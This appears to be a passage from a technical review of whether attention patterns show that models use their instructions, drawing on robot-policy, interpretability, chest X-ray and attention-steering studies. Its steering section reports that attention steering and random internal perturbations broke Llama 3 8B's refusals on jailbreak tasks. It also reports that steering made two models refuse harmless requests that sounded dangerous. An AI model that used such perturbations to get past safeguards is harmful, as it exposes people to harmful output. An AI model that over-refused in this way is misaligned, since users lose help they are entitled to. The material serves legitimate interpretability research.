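The other way was to add a second training objective, which the paper calls linear-decodability supervision. At three layers, a small linear classifier predicts from each image token which parts of the picture belong to the object named in the instruction, and its error is added to the training loss. The researchers discard the classifiers after training. This training included no demonstrations of the new tasks, yet it raised OpenWAM's success rate on them from 5.1% to 65.1%. Its success rate on the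 original tasks fell from 94.0% to 89.2%.

### Attention mass and success

OpenWAM receives its instructions through cross-attention. The image tokens supply the queries, and the prompt tokens supply the keys and values, together with one token for the robot's joint positions. The words of the prompt therefore compete for attention almost entirely with each other, whereas an instruction in a chatbot competes with everything else in the context, including the answer so far. As a result, the attention measure shows which words the image tokens attend to, but not whether the model is relying on the picture instead of the prompt.

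For each instruction, the researchers added up the attention weights on the words that distinguish it from the other instructions for the same scene, such as "white" and "brown". They averaged this sum over 30 layers, 24 heads and 80 image tokens, and called the result attention mass. They compared each instruction's attention mass with its success rate over 20 attempts. They did this for 24 instructions in each of two models, the original OpenWAM and the version whose success rate had risen to 47.76%.

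The rank correlation between attention mass and success across these 48 observations was −0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.250 to 0.212. This is good evidence against a strong link, but a weak one could still exist. Pooling the two models may also hide a link within each model, because one succeeded far more often than the other with about the same attention mass.

The researchers also measured how each kind of training changed attention mass, using a larger set of scenes and including a version of OpenWAM trained longer on more paired demonstrations.

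| Training | Scenes | Attention mass relative to the original model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired demonstrations, 10,000 updates | 255 | 1.006 | 0.961 to 1.055 |
| Paired demonstrations, 50,000 updates | 255 | 0.789 | 0.753 to 0.825 |
| Linear-decodability supervision | 132 | 1.173 | 1.115 to 1.226 |

After 10,000 updates, success had risen from 11.05% to 47.76% with no detectable change in attention mass. After 50,000 updates, attention mass had fallen by about a fifth, even though the instructed object had become much easier to identify from the model's internal vectors. With linear-decodability supervision, attention mass rose by 17%, and the number of new tasks completed on the same 132 scenes rose from 5 to 77.

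*Beyond Linear Decodability* reports that attention mass differed significantly between models that follow instructions and models that don't in two of the three comparisons, so it rejects the claim that attention mass never differs between them. But the two differences went in opposite directions, so their direction did not show whether a model followed instructions. A developer who took higher attention mass as a sign of better instruction following would have concluded that one of these models had not improved and that another might have got worse.

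### Attention from the right object

A more specific attention measure did better. The researchers compared how much attention the distinguishing words received from the instructed object's image tokens and from the other objects' image tokens. They took the logarithm of the ratio, so 0 means no preference.

In the original model, the preference was close to zero on both sets of scenes. It rose in all three cases after training, from 0.011 to 0.071 with 10,000 updates on paired demonstrations, from 0.011 to 0.052 with 50,000, and from 0.028 to 0.239 with linear-decodability supervision. In the last case, the instructed object's tokens attended to the words about 3% more than other objects' tokens did before training, and about 27% more afterwards.

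This measure separates the improved models from the original one each time, which makes sense because the word "white" should matter most where the white shoe is. However, it did not predict which instructions would succeed. When averaged over layers 1 to 10, the measure had a correlation of −0.021 with success over the same 48 observations, with an interval from −0.297 to 0.261. A measure that differs between models on average may therefore not work on single instructions. Three trained versions of one model are also too few to estimate how often the measure would rank new models correctly.

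### Reading the target from internal vectors

The researchers had more success with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. These probes predicted whether an image token belonged to the instructed object or to another object in the scene. A probe that ignores the instruction scores 50%, because each object is the target under one instruction and not under another.

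Averaged over all layers and components, probe accuracy was 51.5% in the original OpenWAM and 77.5% after 50,000 updates on paired demonstrations. Accuracy improved in 253 of 255 scenes. On separate test scenes, probe accuracy was 65.9% for the model with 10,000 updates and 51.4% for the original model.

Across individual instructions, probe accuracy had a pooled rank correlation of 0.52 with success, on a slightly larger set of instructions than was used for attention mass. Much of that correlation comes from the gap between the two models. Within each model it was only about 0.32, and neither correlation was statistically significant. When the analysis allowed for the difference between models, an increase of one standard deviation in probe accuracy multiplied the odds of success by 2.96, which would raise a 20% chance of success to about 43%. This result was only just significant (p =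 0.045).

Probe accuracy clearly distinguished models that followed instructions from models that didn't, and it modestly predicted whether a model would follow an individual instruction. Attention mass predicted neither. The probes had an advantage, because the researchers trained them with labels for the correct object, whereas attention mass requires no training. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. The success of linear-decodability supervision makes that less likely here, because training the model to make the target easier to decode also changed what the robot did.

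### Strengthening the instruction signal

*Beyond Linear Decodability* attributes the failures to competition within the image tokens. The model has learned to favour one object in each scene, and the instruction adds a signal to the object it names. When the learned preference is stronger, the robot repeats its old task.

To separate the two, the researchers run the same scene with two instructions. Let Δ_A be the vector for object A minus the vector for object B when the instruction names A, and let Δ_B be the same difference when the instruction names B. Then

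I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2,  U = (Δ_A + Δ_B) / 2.

I is the part that changes with the instruction, and U is the part that stays the same. U includes the learned preference, but also ordinary visual differences between the objects, which this method can't remove.

Suppose that, along a single direction, a positive value sends the robot to A and a negative value sends it to B. If Δ_A is −2 and Δ_B is −4, then U is −3 and I is 1. The instruction affects the model, but the robot goes to B whichever instruction it gets. If I grows to 4 while U stays at −3, then Δ_A becomes 1 and Δ_B becomes −7, and the robot follows the instruction.

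The measurements are consistent with this explanation. In layer 8 of OpenWAM, on scenes held out from the extra training, linear-decodability supervision increased the length of the average I from 3.4 to 14.1, while the length of the average U fell slightly from 26.1 to 22.9. Both averages kept nearly the same direction, so training mostly amplified a signal that was already there.

The researchers then tested the explanation without any training, by adding 32 times I to the tokens of the instructed object in the original model. This raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Shifting the learned preference from the favoured object to the instructed one had a similar effect, raising success to 50.8%.

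These results are causal evidence that the content of the image tokens controls which object the robot picks. It is less clear that the original instruction signal is responsible for the effect. Both edits use the simulator's outlines of the objects, which gives the model the target's location, and an amplification of 32 times is far beyond anything that occurs naturally. The edits may therefore work partly by marking one object as the thing to grasp. A developer could not use them in a real kitchen without first having a way to locate the named object.

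In a follow-up test, the researchers applied the preference edit at three later layers as well as at layer 8. The tokens that plan the robot's movements then attended more to the marked object, which was the correct one, but the robot did barely better, completing 68 of 132 tasks compared with 67 when they edited layer 8 alone. The extra edits presumably made little difference because the layer 8 edit had already determined which object the robot chose.

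### Amount of attention and influence

The paper also uses activation patching to examine Motus, another robot model. The researchers ran Motus on the same scene with two instructions that differed in one word, then copied internal values from one run into the other. They scored how far the planned movement shifted, from 0 for no change to 1 for a full match with the run the values came from.

In Motus, the instruction's influence came from layers 1 to 10, but attention to the instruction peaked in layers 24 to 28, where patching had a negligible effect. Layer 0 also attended to the instruction more than layers 1 to 10 did, yet patching layer 0 had almost no effect.

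Motus also has a separate module that processes the picture and the instruction together. The tokens that plan the movement gave 61% of their attention to this module's tokens, compared with 33% under uniform attention. But when the researchers replaced the module's tokens with those from an unrelated scene, 98% to 101% of the instruction's effect remained. A heat map of the attention would therefore wrongly suggest that the robot gets its instructions from this module.

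Yet the instruction worked mainly by redirecting attention among the words of the prompt. Copying only the keys from the other run in layers 1 to 10, which changes where the attention goes, gave a score of 0.875 and switched the robot to the other run's type of movement in 28 of 36 tests. Copying the key of only the one word that differed still gave a score of 0.844. Copying only the values had no effect.

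These results come from six of 87 instruction pairs, the only ones for which changing the word reliably changed the movement. All six concerned spatial references or the choice of arm. For these pairs, the total amount of attention was misleading about where the instruction had its effect, but the way attention shifted when the instruction changed was decisive. A measure based on this result would compare a model's attention under two instructions for the same scene, in layers where patching has already shown an effect. It would take more work than reading a heat map, and the comparison of attention mass with success did not test such a measure.

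## Attention evidence on unfamiliar data

Developers can measure attention only on the data they have, so those measurements are useful only if they mean the same thing on new data. In the bracket models they sometimes didn't: a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring brackets at negative depth on unfamiliar strings. Researchers have run similar checks on language models and models that analyse X-rays.

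### Heads with more than one job

Researchers often infer what an attention head does from where it attends on a narrow task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that instead shows a head's attention across a broad sample of text. After using it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, they conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

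One of their examples is a head in an early layer that helps the model keep track of line width. It attends from each line break to an earlier one, which is how previous research had described it. On other text, the same head does two unrelated things. The model's tokeniser splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, so they seem to be distinct.

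Knowing all three of the head's jobs was still not enough to predict its attention. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the examples had suggested that it linked the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. Checking 1776, 1850 and 1945 would have given no reason to expect a different result for 1995.

Another head, in the middle layers, mostly linked the names of places, but it was hard to tell why. Luger and colleagues wrote some test sentences and noticed that the head picked out the place that didn't belong. They then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country when one was foreign. In 98% of these, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

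They also found that the head does this through its query and key matrices. In the model's main vectors, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of +0.17. The matrices reverse the sign, so the cosine between a country's query and its own cities' keys averages −0.47. For cities elsewhere, the average is +0.01, so the foreign city gets the highest score.

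A 98% success rate and a known mechanism were not enough to establish what the head does on ordinary text. Some examples did not involve places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head placed 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention fell to 0.08, as the odd-one-out rule predicts. But when they substituted the 51 other African countries, the median was only 0.27, so the rule leaves much of the original 0.87 unexplained.

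### Why heads are hard to interpret

Luger and colleagues think a head is often the wrong unit to study. Nobody knows what the natural units of attention look like, so researchers use heads instead. One head can combine several units, as the line-width head does. Several heads may also share one unit, although there is no confirmed example in a real language model. Even a correctly isolated unit may have no short description, because the score for a pair of tokens can depend on many dimensions of their vectors at once.

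Luger and colleagues suspect this last problem in a head that helps Claude answer multiple-choice questions. On broader text, the head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for example in a dialogue between two speakers. They could not describe this behaviour precisely enough to test it on every example.

They also looked at only one pair of tokens at a time, which cannot reveal competition between tokens. A head might attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise. If the familiar data never contain A, the head will look as if it simply attends to B. If B is the instruction and A is computer code, the head would attend strongly to the instruction on every ordinary customer email, but stop when a customer pasted in an error message. Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads work this way, but a developer could not rule it out from familiar emails alone.

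Attention heads have become easier to examine on broader data. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that the interpretability site Neuronpedia had made HeadVis available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. A developer who fine-tunes one of these models can look up what a head did before fine-tuning, although the head may behave differently afterwards.

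### Simplified attention patterns

A description such as "this head attends to the last open bracket" leaves out most of the numbers in an attention pattern. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such simplifications hold on out-of-distribution data. They built each simplification into the model and compared its predictions with the original model's.

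Their main models had two layers with one head each, and learned to match brackets of 20 types nested up to 10 deep. Unlike most of Wen and colleagues' bracket models, these learned something close to the stack-like solution. The first layer computed each bracket's depth, and the second attended to the most recent open bracket.

For one simplification, Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings, used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these vectors vary most, and discarded the rest. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose bracket structure had occurred in training. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed from it considerably more often. Anyone relying on the simplified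 model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

Another simplification gives all the attention to the highest-scoring token, much as a reader of a heat map looks for the darkest cell in each row. The simplified model matched the original on new structures but not on strings with deeper nesting than in training. On those strings, the original got about 75% of the closing brackets right, and the simplified model did slightly better. The original sometimes gave its largest weight to the correct bracket but too much to others, and the mixture produced a wrong answer. In those cases, a reader who looked only at the darkest cell would have had reason to think the model was working properly.

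Both simplifications looked accurate on familiar data, but one made the model seem worse at generalising than it was and the other made it seem better. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the error by always adjusting their estimate in the same direction.

Friedman and colleagues think that the first simplification kept only coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These are enough for most familiar strings, but the model needs finer detail for unfamiliar ones. They suggest that the gap might shrink if the simplification were also based on unfamiliar data, but this would not help a developer who has no such data.

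They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which a model can usually predict from nearby text, and larger when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seems to copy such names reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on another language. Following an instruction is probably more like repeating a name than predicting a space, because both require the model to use one particular part of the context precisely.

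### Heads that keep their job after further training

Some heads are much more stable. An induction head helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the current word is "Ada", the head attends to the earlier "Lovelace". In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads in a 124-million-parameter model while its training data changed.

Xu defines a head's selectivity as its attention to the target token divided by the share that token would get under uniform attention, and sets the cutoff for an induction head at 50. In the 256-token test sequences, uniform attention gives each of the other 255 tokens about 0.4%, so a head has to give the target about 20% to qualify.

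The model trained for 17,600 steps on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and then for 8,000 steps on another collection, OpenWebText. The same five heads passed the cutoff at the end of both phases, and their selectivity hardly changed. The share of heads that attended mainly to the first token was 0.201 at both points.

This is encouraging for fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning also continues a model's training on new data. But both collections are English web text, and the second phase used only about half a billion tokens. Xu notes that a switch to computer code, scientific text or other languages might have changed the heads. Xu also took both measurements on the same 2,000 sequences built from random tokens, so although the heads kept their function when the training data changed, the result does not establish that they would perform it on new kinds of input.

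Another of Xu's experiments, on the larger model OLMoE, does test new input. Xu identified four induction heads on random sequences, then removed them while the model read ordinary web text. Where the next token had appeared earlier in the text, removing them reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. Evidence from very artificial data can therefore carry over to real text when the head has a simple, general function.

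The roles of other heads were less stable. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu classified 23 heads as attending mainly to the previous token or to their own position, based on readings at the end of each sequence. Only 18 kept that classification at four earlier positions.

### A clear pattern with poor generalisation

Even a head that is stable and necessary does not guarantee good out-of-distribution performance. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the text mentions a secret code and later asks for it. In one training run, four heads in the first layer were responsible for most of the retrieval. When the model had to produce the code, each of these heads put between 14% and 27% of its attention on the position where the code first appeared, 42 to 95 times as much as on a typical other position.

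Xu measured this after 4,000 training steps. Removing the four heads cut accuracy on familiar examples from 0.84 to 0.15, while removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference. So the heads were attending to the right place and the model depended on them. But its accuracy was only 0.22 on out-of-distribution examples, which had distracting words and a longer gap between the code and the question.

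After 800 training steps, the model generalised well, scoring 0.98 on familiar examples and 0.94 on OOD ones, and it already depended on the same four heads. Its OOD accuracy later collapsed even though it still depended on those heads, so knowing only which heads mattered would not have warned a developer. The heads' attention on the OOD examples may have deteriorated, or later layers may have stopped using the heads' output well. Comparing the heads' attention on the OOD examples at both stages would help to distinguish these explanations.

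Xu repeated the training with five other random seeds, and each run relied on a different set of heads. A list of important heads from one pretrained model is therefore unlikely to apply to another.

### Predicting errors from attention

Instead of interpreting individual heads, researchers can train a classifier on many of them at once. In *Lookback Lens* (2024), Chuang and colleagues used this approach to detect hallucinations in which a language model makes a statement that the supplied document does not support. For each head, they calculated the ratio

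R = C / (C + N),

where C is the average attention weight on a token of the supplied context and N is the average weight on a token of the answer so far. A simple linear classifier then used the ratios from all the heads to judge each passage of the answer.

Because C and N are averages per token, uniform attention gives a ratio of 0.5 however long the document or answer is, which avoids the length problem that affects raw shares of instruction attention. The classifier worked about as well as detectors that used the model's full internal vectors. It also transferred between summarising and question answering, and from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 13-billion-parameter one after the researchers fitted a linear mapping between the two models' heads. This is some of the best evidence that an attention measure can keep its meaning on a new task. However, the classifier can predict whether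 a passage is supported only after the model has started processing the new document, so it can be used to monitor a model in use but not to forecast from familiar data how the model will generalise.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, use the whole attention pattern instead of one ratio per head. They treat each pattern as a 256-by-256 picture, hide half of it, and train their model, AP-MAE, to reconstruct what is hidden from the rest. They first take the logarithm of the attention weights, since a few very large weights, such as those on attention sinks, would otherwise dominate the training.

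Katzy and colleagues trained AP-MAE on 72 million attention patterns from three versions of StarCoder2, a language model for code, as they completed Java programs. They then used the encoded patterns, and their locations in StarCoder2, to predict whether a completion would be correct. The tasks included filling in variable names, numbers, operators and closing brackets. The predictions were right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task.

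The accuracy of predicting from attention whether a model is correct needs to be compared with a baseline. If a code model gets 70% of closing brackets right, someone who always predicts "correct" will be right 70% of the time without looking at any attention. If the model gets only half of them right, 70% prediction accuracy reflects real information in the attention patterns. An accuracy of 55%, at the lower end of the range, would be a weak signal in either case.

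Attention patterns have the same dimensions in every model if the inputs are the same length, so Katzy and colleagues could train AP-MAE on patterns from one StarCoder2 model and apply it to another without retraining. The reconstruction error was between 0.0071 and 0.0076 on the model that supplied the training patterns, and between 0.0076 and 0.0101 on the others. Patterns in the three models are therefore similar enough for AP-MAE to reconstruct them. This similarity does not show that a pattern that accompanies errors in one model also accompanies errors in another, which would have to be true for a developer to reuse the error predictor.

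### Switching off the heads behind the predictions

Katzy and colleagues also removed heads that their error classifier had identified as important. Removing them selectively raised StarCoder2's accuracy on Java completions by up to 13.6%, but performance collapsed when they removed too many.

The improvement suggests that some of these heads contributed to the errors they helped to predict. In the models that turned statements into questions, by contrast, certain heads predicted the model's behaviour, but flattening their attention changed almost nothing. Error classifiers may therefore detect attention patterns that cause errors as well as patterns that are only side effects.

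The collapse is harder to interpret because removing many heads can damage a model regardless of what those heads do. Xu found this in the secret-code model, where removing all 16 heads in the first layer badly damaged general language ability, although only four of them mattered much for retrieving the code. A fair test would compare the collapse with the effect of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Both of Katzy and colleagues' results also concern Java, so they don't show whether the same heads would cause errors in another programming language.

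### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Radiologists can mark where disease appears on a scan, so researchers can compare a heat map with an independent answer. A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used such markings to audit four models that take images and text: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news article about the audit, the team used three public collections of chest X-rays and an extra group of patients with a collapsed lung.

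MAIRA-2's maps overlapped most with the radiologists' markings, followed by MedGemma's and then those of the two LLaVA models. The team also compared the maps with anatomical templates, which mark where a disease usually appears without using the patient's X-ray. In typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates. The maps of MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed evidence of depending on the individual image only in atypical cases.

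Typical cases are uninformative. For example, suppose a disease is in its usual place in 80 of 100 X-rays and elsewhere in the other 20. Model A always highlights the usual place, while Model B examines the image and finds the disease 80% of the time, wherever it is.

| | Correct on 80 typical cases | Correct on 20 atypical cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Model A | 80 | 0 | 80% |
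| Model B | 64 | 16 | 80% |

The two models have identical overall scores, and the one that ignores the image does better on typical cases. The atypical cases separate the models because the competing explanations predict different results there, just as the two bracket rules did on the OOD strings.

The New Indian Express also reports that the models in the audit became worse at locating the disease when the team removed diagnostic information, which fits this explanation. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that a model may make the diagnosis first and then use it to place the heat map. A model that has diagnosed a collapsed lung could highlight the area where one usually appears, and the map would then look like a reason for the diagnosis when it was a result of it.

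Other research points to the same reliance on usual positions. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) asked models to state where a finding was, rather than inferring the location from their attention. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed anatomical position and poorly on those whose position varies.

The Hyderabad team asked two radiologists to judge maps for 124 cases. The radiologists rated MedGemma's maps above MAIRA-2's, reversing the order from the overlap scores. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful to a radiologist, who also needs to examine the area around an abnormality. That is a sensible reason to prefer a map, but the ratings do not show what the model used.

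### Comparing maps with random regions and other images

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses different baselines and reaches a less favourable conclusion about MedGemma. On 637 X-rays, the share of the model's attention inside the box marking the disease averaged 0.037. Moving the box to a nearby position gave 0.042, and random boxes gave 0.048 or 0.052, depending on how the researchers chose them. The model therefore attended to the diseased area slightly less than to other parts of the picture. The same was true of two fine-tuned versions, and of attention measured in nine groups of layers.

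The two studies do not necessarily conflict. They scored the maps in different ways, and a map can respond to the image while most of its attention lies outside the diseased area. For example, *Attention Without Grounding* checked whether the point with the most attention was inside the diseased area on a second set of 643 X-rays. Fine-tuning raised the rate from 7.2% to 42.9%, but the share of attention inside the area never exceeded 21.4%. A developer who looked only at the peak would see a large improvement, even though the total suggests that most of the attention was still outside the diseased area.

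The researchers also scored each X-ray against the heat map from a different X-ray, a control called a shuffled baseline. If a map scores just as well on the wrong image, its score reflects where the model usually attends rather than what is in the image. Two specialised X-ray classifiers clearly beat this baseline on every measure. The test can therefore recognise good maps, and the larger models' poor results do not arise simply because chest X-rays are hard to score.

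For eight medical models, *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) divided the attention map for a medical question by a baseline map for a general request to describe the image. This highlights regions that receive more attention for the question than for the description. It does not remove the anatomical habit that the Hyderabad team found, though. If a question about a collapsed lung always directs attention to the same part of the chest, that part will still stand out after the correction, whatever the X-ray shows.

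### Models that do not need the image

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) examines the problem that a model may answer a question about an X-ray without using the image. Ignoring part of the input can make a model look more robust. *Attention Without Grounding* cites related experiments in which models that were less sensitive to rewording also made less use of the image. One of them, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it had only the text. Such a model could do very well on a test with reworded questions and then fail on X-rays that do not match what the question suggests.

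### A baseline for attention to instructions

Attention to the instruction needs the same kind of baseline. Suppose the instruction always fills the first 30 tokens of the prompt and gets 12% of a model's attention on average. If a new instruction in the same position also gets 12%, that doesn't show that the model is using it, because the figure could have been predicted from the position alone. The attention pattern is informative about a particular prompt only if it differs from the average pattern for prompts with the same layout.

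A developer can calculate that average from other prompts, or score each prompt using the attention pattern from another prompt, as in the shuffled X-ray test. Dividing by the uniform share corrects for length but not for a tendency to attend to a certain position. The probes in the robot experiments avoided this weakness because they compared different instructions for the same scene.

Beating the baseline on familiar prompts is not enough, because a head's behaviour can change on new ones. The most useful familiar prompts are atypical ones, whose instructions ask for something unlikely given the training data. If every familiar prompt is typical, as in the Sokoban training, which used a single set of move names, it may be impossible to tell from attention whether the model is using the instruction or reproducing a pattern from training.

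## Changing attention while a model runs

Researchers test whether attention causes a behaviour by changing the attention in a running model, leaving its parameters alone, and checking whether the output changes. This test is needed because even a good baseline cannot show causation. The effects range from large to undetectable, partly because different ways of changing attention test different things.

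### Four ways to change attention

Attention knockout stops one token from attending to another by setting the attention weight between them to zero, then rescaling the rest of the row to sum to 1. Suppose the last token of a prompt gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token, 0.3 to the instruction and 0.2 to everything else. Knocking out attention to the instruction changes these weights to 0.71, 0 and 0.29. The head no longer attends to the instruction, but it also attends more to the other tokens, and either change could affect the answer.

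Flattening gives every token the same attention weight. Li and colleagues did this in their bracket classifiers. Transplanting replaces a head's attention pattern with one from another run or another moment in the same run. Attention steering adds a bias to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax, so the head gives those tokens more weight.

Knockout and flattening test whether attention is necessary for a behaviour. If a model stops following an instruction when a researcher cuts attention to that instruction, the model needed that attention. Steering tests whether attention is sufficient. If extra attention makes a model follow an instruction it had ignored, that attention was enough to change its behaviour, given everything else the model had learned. This does not prove that low attention caused the original failure, because the extra attention may have compensated for a different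 fault. Transplanting tests necessity if the new pattern removes a behaviour and sufficiency if it restores one.

### Adding a bias to the instruction

Adding a bias B to a token's score multiplies its exponentiated score by M = eᴮ. If the instruction had a share ψ of a head's attention, its new share is

ψ′ = Mψ / (Mψ + 1 − ψ).

Guardieiro and colleagues use this in a method called InstABoost, which adds the same bias to every instruction token in every head and layer. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, adjust the bias to each head instead. Their method, SpotLight, acts only when the instruction's share is below a target, and the bias is then

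B = log(target share / current share).

If the instruction has 10% of the attention and the target is 30%, the bias is log 3, or about 1.1. This triples the exponentiated scores of the instruction tokens, from 0.1 to 0.3 of the old total. The other tokens still contribute 0.9, so the new share is 0.3/1.2, or 25%. SpotLight always falls somewhat short of the target. With a target of 30%, the new share is between 23% and 30%.

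The two methods have very different effects on heads that were not reading the instruction, as the formula shows:

| Instruction's original share | InstABoost, M = 3 | InstABoost, M = 19 | SpotLight, target 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 16% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% | 93% | 40% |

SpotLight increases attention to the instruction in almost every head, including heads that normally do something else. InstABoost with a small bias leaves those heads nearly unchanged and mostly increases attention in heads that already attended to the instruction. With a large bias, it changes both kinds of head.

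### How much steering helps

Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B Instruct and used separate validation examples to choose each method's strength. The table gives average success rates by type of task. For the jailbreak tasks, success means getting the model to answer harmful requests that it normally refuses.

| Task type | Instruction only | SpotLight | InstABoost |
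|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 0.860 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.693 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Jailbreak | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

InstABoost clearly helped with personas and emotions but made little difference to question answering or toxicity. Its largest gain was on the jailbreak tasks, but adding a random vector to the model's internal states succeeded even more often, in 82.5% of cases. Many kinds of disturbance may break the model's refusals, so the gain does not show that the model was following the boosted instruction.

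Too strong a bias makes a model neglect the rest of the prompt. When SpotLight had a target of 40%, a model that was supposed to sound sad while answering "How do you define art?" described its sadness and never mentioned art. Guardieiro and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rules from the instruction compete with rules from the rest of the prompt. If m instruction rules and k other rules apply, the bias divides the weight of each other rule by

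(mM + k) / (m + k).

With one instruction rule and nine others, this factor is 1.2 for M = 3 and 2.8 for M = 19. At M = 19, misleading text must be 2.8 times as strong to override the instruction, but the user's question also loses almost two thirds of its weight.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven released models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using a target of 10%. On IFEval, a test with easily checked instructions, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. The paper reports an average relative gain of 26%, but in its table only the smallest model gained that much, and the average over the seven is about 18%. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by 18.2% on average without steering and by 9.3% with it. Repeating the instructions at every turn also helped, cutting the fall from about 20% to about 5% in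 the two models tested.

Steering also made two models too cautious. With higher targets, they refused more of the harmful requests, as instructed, but also more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A developer who measured only compliance with the safety instruction would see a steady improvement.

Both studies used released, instruction-tuned models, and neither fine-tuned a language model on a narrow dataset and then steered it under a defined distribution shift. In the closest test, Guardieiro and colleagues attacked a small model trained on synthetic logic problems by adding misleading text and repeating it. With a larger bias, it took more repetitions to make the model forget a fact or skip a rule, while accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

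That result concerns resisting misleading text, not following an unfamiliar instruction. In the Sokoban models that ignored renamed moves, raising attention to the new names would help only if later layers could still use those names. The steering studies do not test whether such a model can recover.

### Correcting attention in robots

Steering looks promising for robots because their attention can lag behind a change of instruction. *DeRail* (2026) changes the instruction given to OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model, while keeping the camera image and the robot's position the same. When the instruction changed partway through a task, much of the attention stayed around the gripper and the old target. Across 12 task pairings, a new instruction shifted attention less in the middle of a task than at the start. These results come from observing attention, not changing it, and the attention may lag because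 the model has already selected a movement.

*GuidedAttention* (2026) describes a robot controller that a person can correct while it runs. For each camera image, the controller predicts a few points that matter for the task and extracts visual features at those points. It then plans the movement from these features and the joint positions. If a point is on the wrong cup, a person can move it to the correct one.

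In this design, correcting the attention directly changes what the movement planner receives, whereas in an ordinary transformer, information can bypass the edited attention. The keypoints are also a trained part of the controller, so even a successful correction would not show that editing attention weights can repair an existing model. The successful edits to OpenWAM strengthened the instruction signal in the image tokens and did not directly change attention weights.

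### Attention shifts with little effect on the output

Dangal and Shakya tried to raise attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they thought might help a model carry context through a sentence. They added a bias to these tokens in every head of four base models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA 3.2. With the largest bias, 2.0, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose by 16% in OPT, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in the smaller LLaMA, from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

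Changing attention did not produce the expected improvement. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant change. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 percentage points, although this result comes from only two random seeds. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not control it.

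There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion. The rise in attention is small for a bias of 2.0, which in a single head should have about doubled the attention to these tokens even if they already held 40% of it. The researchers also checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, but the predicted benefits were at longer distances. Finally, they report the effects as changes in "degradation", which their methods section defines as the decline of attention with distance. If the steering test uses the same measure, it compares one attention statistic with another and is weak evidence about behaviour.

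Their separate retrieval test does measure behaviour, by requiring the models to rank a name from an earlier sentence above three distractors. When the name was 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%. OPT had also kept more of its attention at that distance, so the result fits what attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. Better evidence against a link between attention and retrieval is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though their attention had fallen. But the spacing between the facts also changed, which could explain the improvement.

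Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, show how easily a steering experiment can mislead when nobody measures attention with the steering off. They gave flan-t5-small, a small language model, 200 questions that require facts from several passages. They used a graph of related concepts to add a bias meant to direct attention towards the concepts needed for the answer. With the bias on, links between those concepts received 2.758 times as much attention as links involving distracting concepts, and the ratio was above 1 for every question they could measure.

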